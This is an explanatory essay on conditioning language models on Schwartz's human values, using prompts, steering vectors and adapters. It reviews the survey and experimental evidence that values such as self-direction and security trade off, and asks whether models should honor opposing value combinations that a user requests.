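# What a language model should do when asked to honor opposing human values together

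## Human values and models that can be conditioned on them

Value conditioning means making a language model's answers express stated human values, such as security or benevolence, at stated strengths. Suppose a user who is deciding whether to leave a stable job and start a business asks a model for advice that honors both self-direction and security at +2, on a scale from −2 (strongly reject) to +2 (strongly value). Self-direction, the wish to choose one's own course, favors starting the business, while security favors keeping the job. Decades of surveys suggest that people who put one of these values first tend to put the other low, so the user has asked for an unusual combination. Whether this pattern in people should change what the model does is an open question.

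### The ten values and their order

The vocabulary comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who set out a theory of basic values in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates his definition of a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and guides the life of a person or group. Someone who values security, for example, values it at work, at home and when voting. Attitudes and norms are narrower because they attach to particular actions or objects. People also rank their values, and Schwartz (2022) holds that the ranking is what guides behavior, because almost any action bears on several values at once and people act on the trade-off among them.

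The original theory has ten values. The angles in the table assume even spacing around a circle, which is a simplification.

| Angle | Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Universalism |
| 36° | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Benevolence |
| 72° | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change | Tradition |
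| 108° | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Conformity |
| 144° | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Security |
| 180° | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Power |
| 216° | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Achievement |
| 252° | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Hedonism |
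| 288° | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | Stimulation |
| 324° | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation | Self-direction |

The list forms a circle, so security sits next to power. Schwartz ordered the values by asking what happens when a person tries to express two of them in a single decision. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. He placed values that one act can easily serve next to each other, and values that clash on opposite sides. He also considered whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for others, and later added whether it protects against anxiety or expresses growth. The boundaries between values are soft, and Schwartz and his coauthors compare the circle to the continuum of colors, which people divide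 into named segments for convenience.

The four higher-order groups form two axes, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. The user with the business plan is asking the model to honor values at both ends of the first axis.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) places twenty values 18 degrees apart on the circle and uses the cosine of the angle between two values as their theoretical similarity. With ten evenly spaced values, the same rule gives 0.81 for neighbors, 0.31 for values two steps apart, −0.31 at three steps, −0.81 at four and −1 for opposites. The theory supports these numbers only loosely. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values that look exactly opposite may not be the pair that conflicts most. In the original drawing, tradition and conformity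 share one wedge, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values across from it.

The refined theory of 2012 divides the same circle into nineteen values. It splits self-direction into thought and action, splits security into personal and societal, and moves tradition next to societal security. In the business plan, the user mostly stands to lose personal security and gain self-direction in action. Schwartz and his coauthors expect self-direction in action to conflict most with conformity to rules, and self-direction in thought to conflict most with tradition. In the order that Abootorabi and colleagues use, personal security lies seven steps, or 126 degrees, from self-direction in action, which gives a similarity of about −0.59. The two values still conflict, but less than the ten-value circle implies. Anyone who builds the circle into a model has to choose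 a version, and that choice changes how strongly the values in a request appear to conflict.

### Conditioning a model on one value or several

The simplest way to condition a model on a value is to name the value in the prompt. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) gave a 13-billion-parameter open model the instruction "Generate a short response that aligns with the value", followed by the name of a value. They tested this prompt on 1,000 everyday dialogues and used a classifier to detect whether each continuation expressed the value. On a score from 0 to 1, the prompt that named the value reached 0.83, against 0.57 for a neutral prompt. They argue for prompting because training fixes values in a model's weights, while the values that suit a conversation change with the people in it.

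A prompt combines values by listing them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) pairs each value with an intensity, worded from "strongly rejects" at −2 to "strongly values" at +2. The user's request becomes two such pairs. The format accepts any list, even an incoherent one, and the model has to work out from the wording how the values fit together.

A second method changes the model's internal activations. At each layer of the network, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which later layers compute the next token. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, describe the standard recipe. One collects responses that comply with a value and responses that do not, averages the hidden states of each set, and subtracts:

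d = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻)

The result d is a steering vector. During generation one adds it to the hidden state h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the value. No weights change.

Combining values here usually means adding their vectors. For the business question, the edit would be h ← h + α(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the vector for self-direction and d₂ the vector for security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, steer this way with two values at a time, because using more tended to dilute each direction and risked less coherent text. They also note that addition assumes the values act independently, and that values in tension may partly cancel. If the vectors for self-direction and security had equal length and pointed in exactly opposite directions, their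 sum would be zero and the model would answer as though it had not been steered.

Vectors can also fail by being too similar. Mittal and colleagues worked with 21 organizational values, such as integrity and accountability. They first built each vector by contrasting responses that followed every relevant value with responses that violated them all. The resulting vectors were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.94, because each had captured a general tendency to comply. Adding two of them strengthens that tendency and adds very little of either value in particular. The researchers then contrasted two responses to the same scenario, one from a prompt that listed all the relevant values and one from a prompt that omitted a single value. This reduced the overlap but did not give them independent control of each value. The effect of adding vectors therefore depends on how researchers build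 them, as well as on how the values relate in people.

The third method is fine-tuning, usually with a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter for each of the ten values in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements expressing the values and had each model rate, from 1 to 6, how far each statement motivated its actions. To weaken a value, they changed the model's ratings for that value to 1, kept its ratings for the other nine, and trained the adapter on the result. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained adapters to strengthen a value, using pairs of responses in which one expresses the value strongly and the other does not.

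Adapters combine much as vectors do. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the weight changes for self-direction and security, the combined model has weights W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths. Poole and Jahanbakhsh raise the same concern about independence for adapters.

A model prompted to honor both self-direction and security can reconcile them in light of the user's savings, family and plans. Adding vectors or adapters together blends the two values by a fixed rule that ignores those details, although the steered model still reads them. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing which values to use for each question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiply a user's score for each value, measured against that user's average, by a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the value's relevance to the question, and condition on the two values with the highest products. For a user who scores high on both self-direction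 and security, a question about quitting a job could well select both, and the conflict between them would remain.

### Steerable pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways in which a model can serve people who disagree, including steerable pluralism. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes A if, given a question x and any attribute a in A, it produces a response that faithfully reflects a, meaning that the response is consistent with a or follows from it. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group.

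Of their three ideals, only the steerable model follows values that the user has named. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would set out the case for resigning and the case for staying. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If 30 percent of that population would advise resigning, the model would advise it in 30 percent of its replies.

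Sorensen and colleagues allow for several attributes at once by letting each element of A be a set. A set can include both self-direction and security, but their definition doesn't settle what counts as faithful when the two conflict. Mere consistency with both values is easy to achieve, and a cautious plan for starting a business might qualify. Kim and colleagues' extension is stricter, requiring the measured intensity of every requested value to be close to the intensity requested. An answer that expresses both values mildly would then fail a request for +2 and +2, even if it were sensible advice.

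Sorensen and colleagues also accept that developers may rule out some attributes, such as hate speech. They want models that can follow many attributes "within an acceptable range". Their definition does not determine whether an odd combination of individually acceptable values falls inside that range.

### What "opposing" can mean

People call values opposed for at least three different reasons, and the arguments about combining them go wrong when these run together.

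A request can contain contradictory instructions about a single value. If a saved profile sets security at +2 and a new message sets it at −2, no answer can follow both, because it would have to strongly endorse and strongly reject the same value. The model has to find out which instruction applies.

Self-direction and security are opposed in the sense that people seldom put both first. This is a statistical claim about populations and allows exceptions, so setting both values to +2 is not logically contradictory. Schwartz writes that people do pursue competing values, not in a single act but "through different acts, at different times, and in different settings." For example, a person might take risks at work but not with the mortgage.

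Finally, whether a particular decision can serve both values depends on the options as much as on the values. If the user must either resign this month with no savings or drop the idea, one value has to be sacrificed. If the employer offers a year's leave, or the business can start in the evenings, one plan may serve both fairly well. Such a plan fits Schwartz's remark because it pursues the two values through different acts. Values that are not opposites on the circle can also conflict. Nie and colleagues give the case of someone just out of debt whose struggling friend asks for a large loan. Refusing would serve security and lending would serve benevolence, yet these values are only three steps apart on the ten-value circle.

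Schwartz placed values opposite each other because he expected them to clash within single decisions, and a lifetime of such clashes could plausibly teach people to rank one above the other. That could explain why two opposing values seldom come first together, but their rarity as a pair doesn't show that they conflict in the question at hand. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no response can maximize all values at once because values are inherently in tension. Their argument is persuasive for all nineteen values together, but to tell whether one pair conflicts on one question, someone has to look at the options.

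Such conflicts are common enough to matter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a value tension in 25 percent of the requests for personal advice. They define a tension as a conflict between values from different higher-order groups, which includes many pairs that are not exact opposites.

A model could respond in three ways when a user asks for both self-direction and security at full strength. It could follow the human pattern, treating the two values as a trade-off and shifting the request toward combinations that people hold. It could instead carry out whatever combination the user names, on the view that how common a set of values is among other people gives no reason to overrule the user. Or it could accept the combination as stated and settle a conflict only when a particular question, such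 as whether to resign this month, forces a choice.

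## How surveys showed which values trade off

The idea that some values oppose each other began as an argument about actions, which researchers later tested with questionnaires. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) reasons that actions taken in pursuit of one value have psychological, practical and social consequences that can help or hinder the pursuit of another. A person who works every weekend for a promotion has little time for a friend who needs help, so achievement can obstruct benevolence. Accepting inherited customs tends to discourage people from seeking novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead people to act in ways that those close to them approve of.

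Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that "freedom" and "obedient" represent opposing values even though the words aren't antonyms. An employee who cares a great deal about both will feel torn whenever a superior asks for something objectionable. Bardi and colleagues expect people to escape this discomfort in the long run by caring more about one value and less about the other.

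That step turns a claim about single acts into a prediction about populations. People who rate self-direction higher than other people do should tend to rate security lower. Researchers can test this with surveys, but surveys cannot record the repeated conflicts that would explain the pattern.

### The two questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 abstract values, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Respondents first pick and rate their most and least important values, then rate the others relative to those.

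Schwartz asked people to rate values rather than rank them, partly because people are only loosely aware of conflicts between their values when they make everyday choices. Ranking forces a trade-off, since moving security up moves something else down. With ratings, a person can give both freedom and social order a 7, so any opposition in the raw answers comes from the respondents and not from the format. However, centering, the usual correction for people who rate everything high, creates some opposition itself.

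The abstract wording worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling, so Schwartz and his collaborators developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person without using the word "value", and respondents say how much that person is like them. One portrait reads: "She likes surprises. It is important to her to have an exciting life." The latest version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and answers run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The European Social Survey, a large survey repeated every two years, uses a 21-item version. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), researchers can distinguish only seven of the ten original values with that version.

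### From ratings to a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns ratings into a picture. Suppose several hundred people rate self-direction, benevolence, security and achievement. A researcher first computes the correlation r between the ratings for each pair of values. A correlation of 1 means the two ratings rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

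Say that self-direction and security correlate at −0.6, as do benevolence and achievement, and that the other four pairs all correlate at 0.2. These numbers are invented for the example. The researcher now needs distances, with high correlations becoming short distances and low ones becoming long. One formula that does this is

d = √(2(1 − r))

The correlation between two values can be expressed as a distance. If one rescales each value's ratings to have a mean of zero and a length of 1, each list of ratings can be treated as an arrow. The squared distance between the tips of two arrows is then 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the two values. Two values with a correlation of 1 are at distance 0, and two with a correlation of −1 are at distance 2.

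In the example, the pairs at 0.2 get a distance of √1.6, or about 1.26, and the pairs at −0.6 get √3.2, or about 1.79. Four points on a sheet of paper match all six distances if they form a square with sides of about 1.26. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each diagonal is 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2, which gives the distance needed for the pairs at −0.6. The order around the square is self-direction, benevolence, security and achievement, so self-direction is across from security.

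Real data seldom fit so neatly, and a computer moves the points around until the remaining misfit is as small as it can make it. The usual measure of misfit is Stress:

Stress = √( Σ(map distance − target distance)² / Σ(map distance)² )

The sums run over all pairs of values. For the square above, Stress is 0. If the opposing pairs correlated at −0.2, their target distance would shrink to 1.55 while the sides stayed at 1.26, and no square has those proportions. The closest square has sides of about 1.18 and diagonals of about 1.67, which gives a Stress of about 0.07. Bardi and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which 0.20 is a fair fit, 0.10 is good and 0 is perfect.

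Schwartz's early studies used a less strict variant, smallest space analysis, in which the map only needs to match the rank order of the distances. The square would fit the −0.2 data perfectly under that rule, because its diagonals are still longer than its sides.

The map also leaves out how high the correlations are overall. If neighbors correlated at 0.6 and opposites at 0.2, the distances would be 0.89 and 1.26, and the result would again be an exact square, even though people who rated self-direction highly would also tend to rate security highly. Opposite positions on a map therefore show only that two values go together less than other pairs do. The correlations themselves show whether people who rate one higher tend to rate the other lower. The map is thus far from enough to justify the cosine rule that Abootorabi and colleagues use, which gives exact opposites a similarity of −1.

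### What the maps looked like

Most later work refers to the map in Schwartz's 1992 study. It averages results from 36 samples in 20 countries and has 56 points, one for each survey item. Schwartz drew lines out from the center to divide the points into wedge-shaped regions. He counted a region as evidence for a value if at least 70 percent of its items were ones he had judged beforehand to express that value. All ten values had their own region, in the order he had predicted. The only surprise was that tradition lay outside conformity, and he revised the theory to include this. Because averaging removes country-specific patterns as well as noise, Schwartz treats the map as a prototype to compare single samples against.

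By 1994 he had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. Most samples were of schoolteachers or university students. He drew a separate map for each sample and counted how many swaps of adjacent values were needed to restore the predicted order. Ten samples needed no swaps, and the median was 1.7. In all but one sample, the count was significantly lower than for a random ordering. Values that were intermixed on a map were nearly always neighbors in the predicted order, as one would expect if each value blends into the next.

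Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement lay opposite self-transcendence in 94. Schwartz concluded that these two dimensions are very nearly universal but that the precise order of the ten values is not.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen-value version in 2012 with 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries, and the maps largely followed the predicted order. A decade later, in the most extensive test, Schwartz and Cieciuch gathered answers to the 57-item questionnaire from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The map that pooled all the groups had the nineteen values in exactly the predicted order. They then compared each group's map with the pooled one on each axis, using a coefficient where 1 is a perfect match and values above 0.90 count as equivalent. All 49 groups were above 0.90 on the horizontal axis, and 40 were on the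 vertical axis. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85 on the vertical axis, which indicates a clear mismatch.

Some of the nineteen values are harder to measure than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured each value with three items and used Cronbach's alpha to check how consistently people answered them. They treated 0.60 as the minimum for such short scales. Fifteen values reached it in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction in thought did so in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4.

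The result for personal security matters for the user considering leaving a stable job, because that is the kind of security at risk. Noisy measurement usually pulls correlations toward zero, so the survey gives only an imprecise estimate of how strongly personal security trades off against self-direction in action. Scores for the ten broader values are more reliable, with nine of the ten reaching 0.60 in at least 44 groups, but those values are less precisely defined.

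Two values can trade off across people even if the typical person dismisses neither. Schwartz and Cieciuch report how far above or below a respondent's own average each value tends to fall. In the median group, self-direction in action is 0.60 above that average and personal security is 0.28 above it, and most groups give both values more than average weight. The correlations describe how people differ around those levels.

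### Evidence beyond a single set of ratings

All of these maps depend on people rating their own values on one occasion. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, worried that respondents might adjust their answers to look consistent. Someone who has just rated "obedient" highly may feel they should rate "freedom" lower. The circle would then reflect people's theories about which values clash rather than the priorities they live by.

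Researchers also measured response times, which are harder for participants to control. Forty-four psychology students at Cardiff University rated 20 pairs of values, one value straight after the other, and counted backwards for ten seconds between pairs to clear their minds. If two values are linked in memory, thinking about one should speed up judgments about the other. The students rated the second value faster when it was closely related or opposed to the first than when the two were a moderate distance apart on the circle of values. One opposing pair was "honest", a benevolence value, and "intelligent", an achievement value. Opposing values are evidently connected in people's minds, but faster responses alone don't show that the values conflict.

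In a second experiment, Pakizeh and colleagues asked 52 students which of two values mattered more to them. The students took longest to choose between similar values and chose faster as the values got farther apart on the circle. Opposing values may be quick to choose between because most people have already decided which side of the circle they favor and only need to recall the answer. In a third experiment, similarity of meaning between the words did not explain the pattern.

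Bardi and colleagues studied how people's values change. If the circle reflects a continuing tension, a person who comes to care more about security should come to care less about self-direction. They measured the values of four groups of people twice and calculated how far each value had moved up or down in each person's ranking. They then mapped these changes, placing values that rose and fell together close to each other. They drew each map once without restrictions and once with the four higher-order groups of values restricted to the quadrants that Schwartz's theory assigns them.

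| Participants | Time between surveys | Stress, unrestricted map | Stress, map held to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 high-school students in Germany and neighboring countries | 9 months | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 129 university students in the UK | 1 year | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 university students in the UK | 3 months | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 135 adults in Australia | 2 years | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Forcing the map to match the theory worsened the fit only slightly in three of the groups. In the three-month study, it pushed Stress past the level that counts as fair, partly because stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbors on the circle, changed in opposite directions. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values may need time to settle into the pattern after a change, but one short study isn't enough to establish that.

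The pattern is real but approximate. In a separate analysis, two dimensions accounted for only 33 to 36 percent of the variation in how values changed, so most of the change was either noise or something the circle doesn't describe. All four groups also came from Western countries. Still, the study indicates that the opposition found in surveys isn't only a difference between types of people, such as the cautious and the adventurous. If it were, there would be no particular reason for one person's values to shift in this way over time.

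Experiments can go further than surveys by deliberately changing one value. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, began with a technique called value self-confrontation, in which people receive feedback that makes them dissatisfied with how much importance they give a value. People usually respond by giving that value more importance. Among the values the feedback had not mentioned, those with compatible motives also rose in importance, those with opposing motives fell, and those at right angles on the circle did not change.

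They then tested behavior through priming, which means bringing an idea to mind, often without drawing attention to the purpose, and seeing what people do next. Two of the experiments used security and self-direction, the pair in the business question. Participants primed with security cleaned more and showed less curiosity, and priming with self-direction had the reverse effects. In another experiment, people primed with achievement did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while people primed with benevolence helped more and did worse at the puzzle.

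According to a summary by the Common Cause Foundation, a campaign group, the 112 psychology students in the puzzle experiment included a control group that had memorized neutral material. The benevolence group found fewer words in the puzzle than the control group did, so thinking about benevolence appears to have reduced achievement behavior rather than merely failed to encourage it. A comparison between the two primed groups alone could not have shown this difference.

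This is the most direct evidence for Schwartz's account of conflict, but it deserves some caution because psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of priming on behavior. Tidying up and being curious are also very different from decisions about jobs and savings, which people have months to think over.

Schwartz and colleagues related values to everyday behavior among 1,857 respondents in four countries and found that trade-offs between values predicted what people did. The values a behavior expresses mattered, and so did the opposing values that discourage it. For the business question, this suggests that how much someone values self-direction is a poor guide to whether they will resign unless one also knows how much they value security.

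### Where the pattern weakens

Multidimensional scaling is biased toward producing circles, and researchers often judge the result by eye. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, therefore fitted an equation in which the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows toward 180 degrees. They collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They sorted the tables, which differed too much to pool, into eight clusters with similar correlations and tested each cluster separately.

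Three clusters, containing 151 of the 318 tables, fitted the circle well. Many of their samples came from German-speaking and Latin European countries. Two other clusters, containing 79 tables, clearly didn't fit. In these, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power were grouped on one side, and universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security on the other. One of the two consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, but other Eastern European samples belonged to a cluster with a nearly circular order, so region alone doesn't explain the poor fit. In a small cluster that relied heavily on the older, abstract questionnaire, all ten values fell in one half of the circle.

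Steinmetz and colleagues also estimated the correlation between values at exactly opposite points, after allowing for measurement error. In the three clusters that fitted well, it ranged from −0.20 to 0.04, far weaker than the −0.6 of the worked example. In the small crowded cluster it was 0.62, so people who rated one value highly tended to rate its opposite highly too. This is probably because some people agree with nearly everything, a response style that raises every correlation and hides part of any trade-off. The estimated size of the trade-off therefore depends on how researchers correct for response style, but no correction shows that a high rating for one value always or nearly always means a low rating for its opposite.

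Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, tried to measure the flattening of the circle directly. They used 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey and described the circle by its two diagonals. The growth–protection axis runs from self-direction and universalism to security and power. The personal–social axis runs from values that concern oneself, such as power and self-direction, to values that concern others and the group, such as universalism and security. For each sample, they estimated how much of the variation in answers was explained by each axis and how much by the general tendency to agree.

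The growth–protection axis explained 22 percent of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2 percent in Turkey in 2008. It explained less than 5 percent in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, while the personal–social axis explained at least 10 percent in every sample. Across countries, the growth–protection share correlated at 0.76 with an index of development that combined income, secure employment, women's seats in parliament, broadband access and research jobs. Earlier researchers had found the same tendency and concluded that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall object to the word "somewhat" because, they argue, at 2 percent the circle has become an ellipse or even a line.

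Part of the flattening may come from the questionnaire. The survey used the short, 21-item form, and the samples with the strongest tendency to agree with everything also had the weakest growth–protection axis. In the later study by Schwartz and Cieciuch, which used the full 57 items, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine matched the pooled map on both axes. That doesn't settle whether the questionnaire contributed to the flattening, because the matching coefficient compares the relative positions of values along an axis, not the axis's length, so a flattened map can still match. The three samples were also small, with average ages of about 24.

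The newer data give Strack and Dobewall some support. On Schwartz and Cieciuch's map, the horizontal axis runs from personal to social values and the vertical axis from growth to protection. All 49 groups matched on the personal–social axis, and the mismatches, including Turkey's, are on the growth–protection axis.

Flattening the circle matters less than it might seem for self-direction and security, because these values lie at opposite ends of both diagonals. If the contrast between growth and protection fades, they still differ as a personal and a social value, and the same holds for the other opposing pairs among the ten. Flattening does change how neighboring values relate. Security sits beside power on Schwartz's circle, but in the clusters that Steinmetz and colleagues found to fail the test, the two fall on opposite sides of the main divide, as do self-direction and universalism.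 A request for both security and power would look coherent to anyone using the circle, even in populations where the two values are opposed.

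## The case for building the human pattern into models

Even a weak and uneven pattern in people might be worth building into a model. On this view, a model asked for self-direction and security at +2 each should lower one value or both unless it has a good reason not to. Four arguments support this, but they draw on researchers who mostly argued for something narrower, so it matters which steps in each argument are theirs.

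### Resemblance to a person

People often give a model a value profile so that it will answer as a certain kind of person would. Few real people rank both self-direction and security at the top, so a model that faithfully plays a persona with that ranking serves this purpose poorly.

This argument relies on a test from *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether the answers a model gives in one conversation could plausibly have come from a single person by comparing them with the correlations among human values. In the paper's example, someone who rates power over others highly is unlikely to rate benevolence highly too.

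Six models answered the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, with all the items in one prompt. The models were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each model answered 300 times under each of five prompts, once with no randomness in its word choice and once with a moderate amount.

One prompt contained only the instructions. The others also described who the model should answer as, using a title and surname, a set of demographic details, a short persona that the model had written itself, or a "value anchor". The anchor prompt read "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". These phrases came from a different questionnaire, so the model couldn't just match the wording of the items.

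For each model and prompt, the researchers correlated the nineteen values across runs and drew a multidimensional scaling (MDS) map. They lined it up with a map of Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data and measured the misfit by adding up the squared distances between matching points. A misfit of 0 would mean the aligned maps were identical.

| Prompt | Misfit to the human map (range over models and temperatures) |
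|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Persona written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Anchoring gave the closest match outright in ten of the twelve combinations of model and randomness setting. With instructions alone, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first among the nineteen values, while humans rank it sixteenth. Caring for people close to it came eighteenth, while humans rank that value first.

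Rozen and colleagues then looked at how anchoring works. The prompt mentioned only one value, but the models adjusted their scores for the other eighteen to fit it. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors on the value circle scored nearly as high, and scores kept falling toward the far side. In every model except the smaller Gemma, the curve looked like a sine wave.

That curve is enough to produce the circle. Suppose a run anchored at angle φ gives the value at angle θ a score of A cos(θ − φ). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values across runs is

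r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

Neighbors then correlate strongly, opposites correlate at −1, and MDS returns a perfect circle. Real runs are noisier, but the calculation shows that comparing maps could miss differences in how strongly values oppose each other. Where the circle fitted people best, Steinmetz and colleagues estimated correlations no lower than −0.20. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, rated the values in their conversations and found correlations that fell from 0.26 for neighbors to −0.17 for opposites. An anchored model may well treat opposing values as much more opposed than people do.

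The six models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested seven models, including the newer Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, with prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." Every model produced a circular map, and the links between values and behavior, such as giving to charity, mostly resembled the human ones. The researchers also point out that up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. An equal mix of the ten value prompts matched human value structure with an average score of 79.4 out of 100, which rose to 82.8 when they let the model without a value prompt stand in for those people.

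Both teams wanted realistic simulated participants, and neither argues that a model should correct a user who asks for opposing values. The case for building in the human pattern is sound for simulation, because a psychologist who generates a thousand survey respondents should worry if hundreds of them put both power and universalism first.

The argument is much weaker against a single profile. If two values correlate at −0.2 and ratings follow a normal distribution, about 22 percent of people are above average on both, compared with 25 percent if the values were unrelated. The user with the business plan is also a real person, so at least one person already has that combination of values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a simpler way to make their test profiles resemble real people, which was to take them from a survey of 959 Americans.

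### Side effects on values nobody mentioned

A user may name only one or two values, but steering a model toward them also changes others. Anyone who knows the value circle can predict these changes if they follow it. If they follow no known pattern, a request for more security could make the model less benevolent without the user noticing. Developers should therefore prefer models whose values change together as human values do.

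Some models already follow the human pattern. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o toward power lowered its universalism score by 1.10 and raised its achievement score by 0.49, and that several other pairs moved in the expected directions. Abootorabi and colleagues found that steering methods that preserve the circle of values also shift related values in more human-like ways, while other methods reach the target value about as well but affect other values less predictably. Poole and Jahanbakhsh see a practical benefit in the pattern because they can steer toward only two values at a time. Each target also moves the answer toward neighboring values and away from opposing ones, so two targets cover more than two of the values in a user's profile.

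*Human Values Matter* (2026) uses the pattern as a routine check on agents prompted to hold a value. It scores how well the resulting changes in the agents' other values agree with the human correlations. The agents scored 0.47 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper calls high, but whether those scores are high depends on what random changes would have scored.

The best evidence against the argument comes from Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They had two small models answer value questions in 100 different roles and used the answers to graph which values seemed to influence which others. They then tested how well this graph predicted what else would change when they steered one value, compared with a graph that GPT-4o had drawn from Schwartz's theory. Values marked as likely to change on the model's own graph did so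 57 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 51 percent for the theory-based graph. In all four comparisons, the values left unmarked on the theory-based graph changed more often than the marked ones.

The models were a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both old by now. Many of the 17 values, such as resilience and breadth of interest, aren't on Schwartz's list, and a graph drawn by GPT-4o only roughly approximates his circle. A defender of the human pattern could also reply that if small models don't follow it, developers should train them to.

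Still, the result shows that a model can be predictable without being human-like. A developer who has measured how a model's values shift can foresee side effects whether or not they follow the human pattern. The human pattern also lets users guess the side effects without reading the measurements, but this advantage is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether users guess correctly.

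### Promises that no answer can keep

If a settings page has nineteen sliders, one for each value, and lets a user set them all to +2, it implies that the answers will fully express all nineteen. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no response can do that. A system that accepts every combination without comment therefore implies more than it can deliver, and the value circle shows where it is most likely to fall short. This conclusion goes beyond what they claim.

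Models seem able to combine compatible values. When Kim and colleagues steered a model toward caring and dependability together, it expressed benevolence with an intensity of 6.7 on their measure, compared with 6.5 when they steered it toward benevolence directly. Steering toward power and security together produced as much "face", the wish to protect one's public image, as steering toward face itself. But the values in each combination share motives, so these results are little evidence of whether a model can combine opposing values.

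A developer would need to know that two values conflict on every question to reject the pair before seeing the question. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) gives this idea a formal basis, using Schwartz's account of how actions bring values into conflict to derive pairs that always conflict, which it calls inherently conflicting. Self-direction and security would have to be such a pair, but the option of a year's leave shows that they aren't. The argument justifies warning the user that some answers will fall short of the request, but not changing the request.

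### Values the user left out

Advice about quitting a job can involve more values than self-direction and security. The user's parents may disapprove, which involves conformity, and a partner may depend on the income, which involves benevolence. The model has to assume something about these values even if the user never mentioned them. It can guess better from how values correlate in humans than by treating every unmentioned value as average, so it should use those correlations.

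The size of the improvement follows from the correlation. If z₁ is how many standard deviations a person is above average on a named value, the best linear guess for an unnamed one is

z₂ = r z₁

If self-direction and security correlate at r = −0.2, a user two standard deviations above average on self-direction would be predicted to score 0.4 standard deviations below average on security. That prediction explains r², or 4 percent, of the variation in security scores. For neighboring values that correlate at 0.26, the figure is about 7 percent. A single value therefore reveals little about the rest, though predictions improve as the user names more values.

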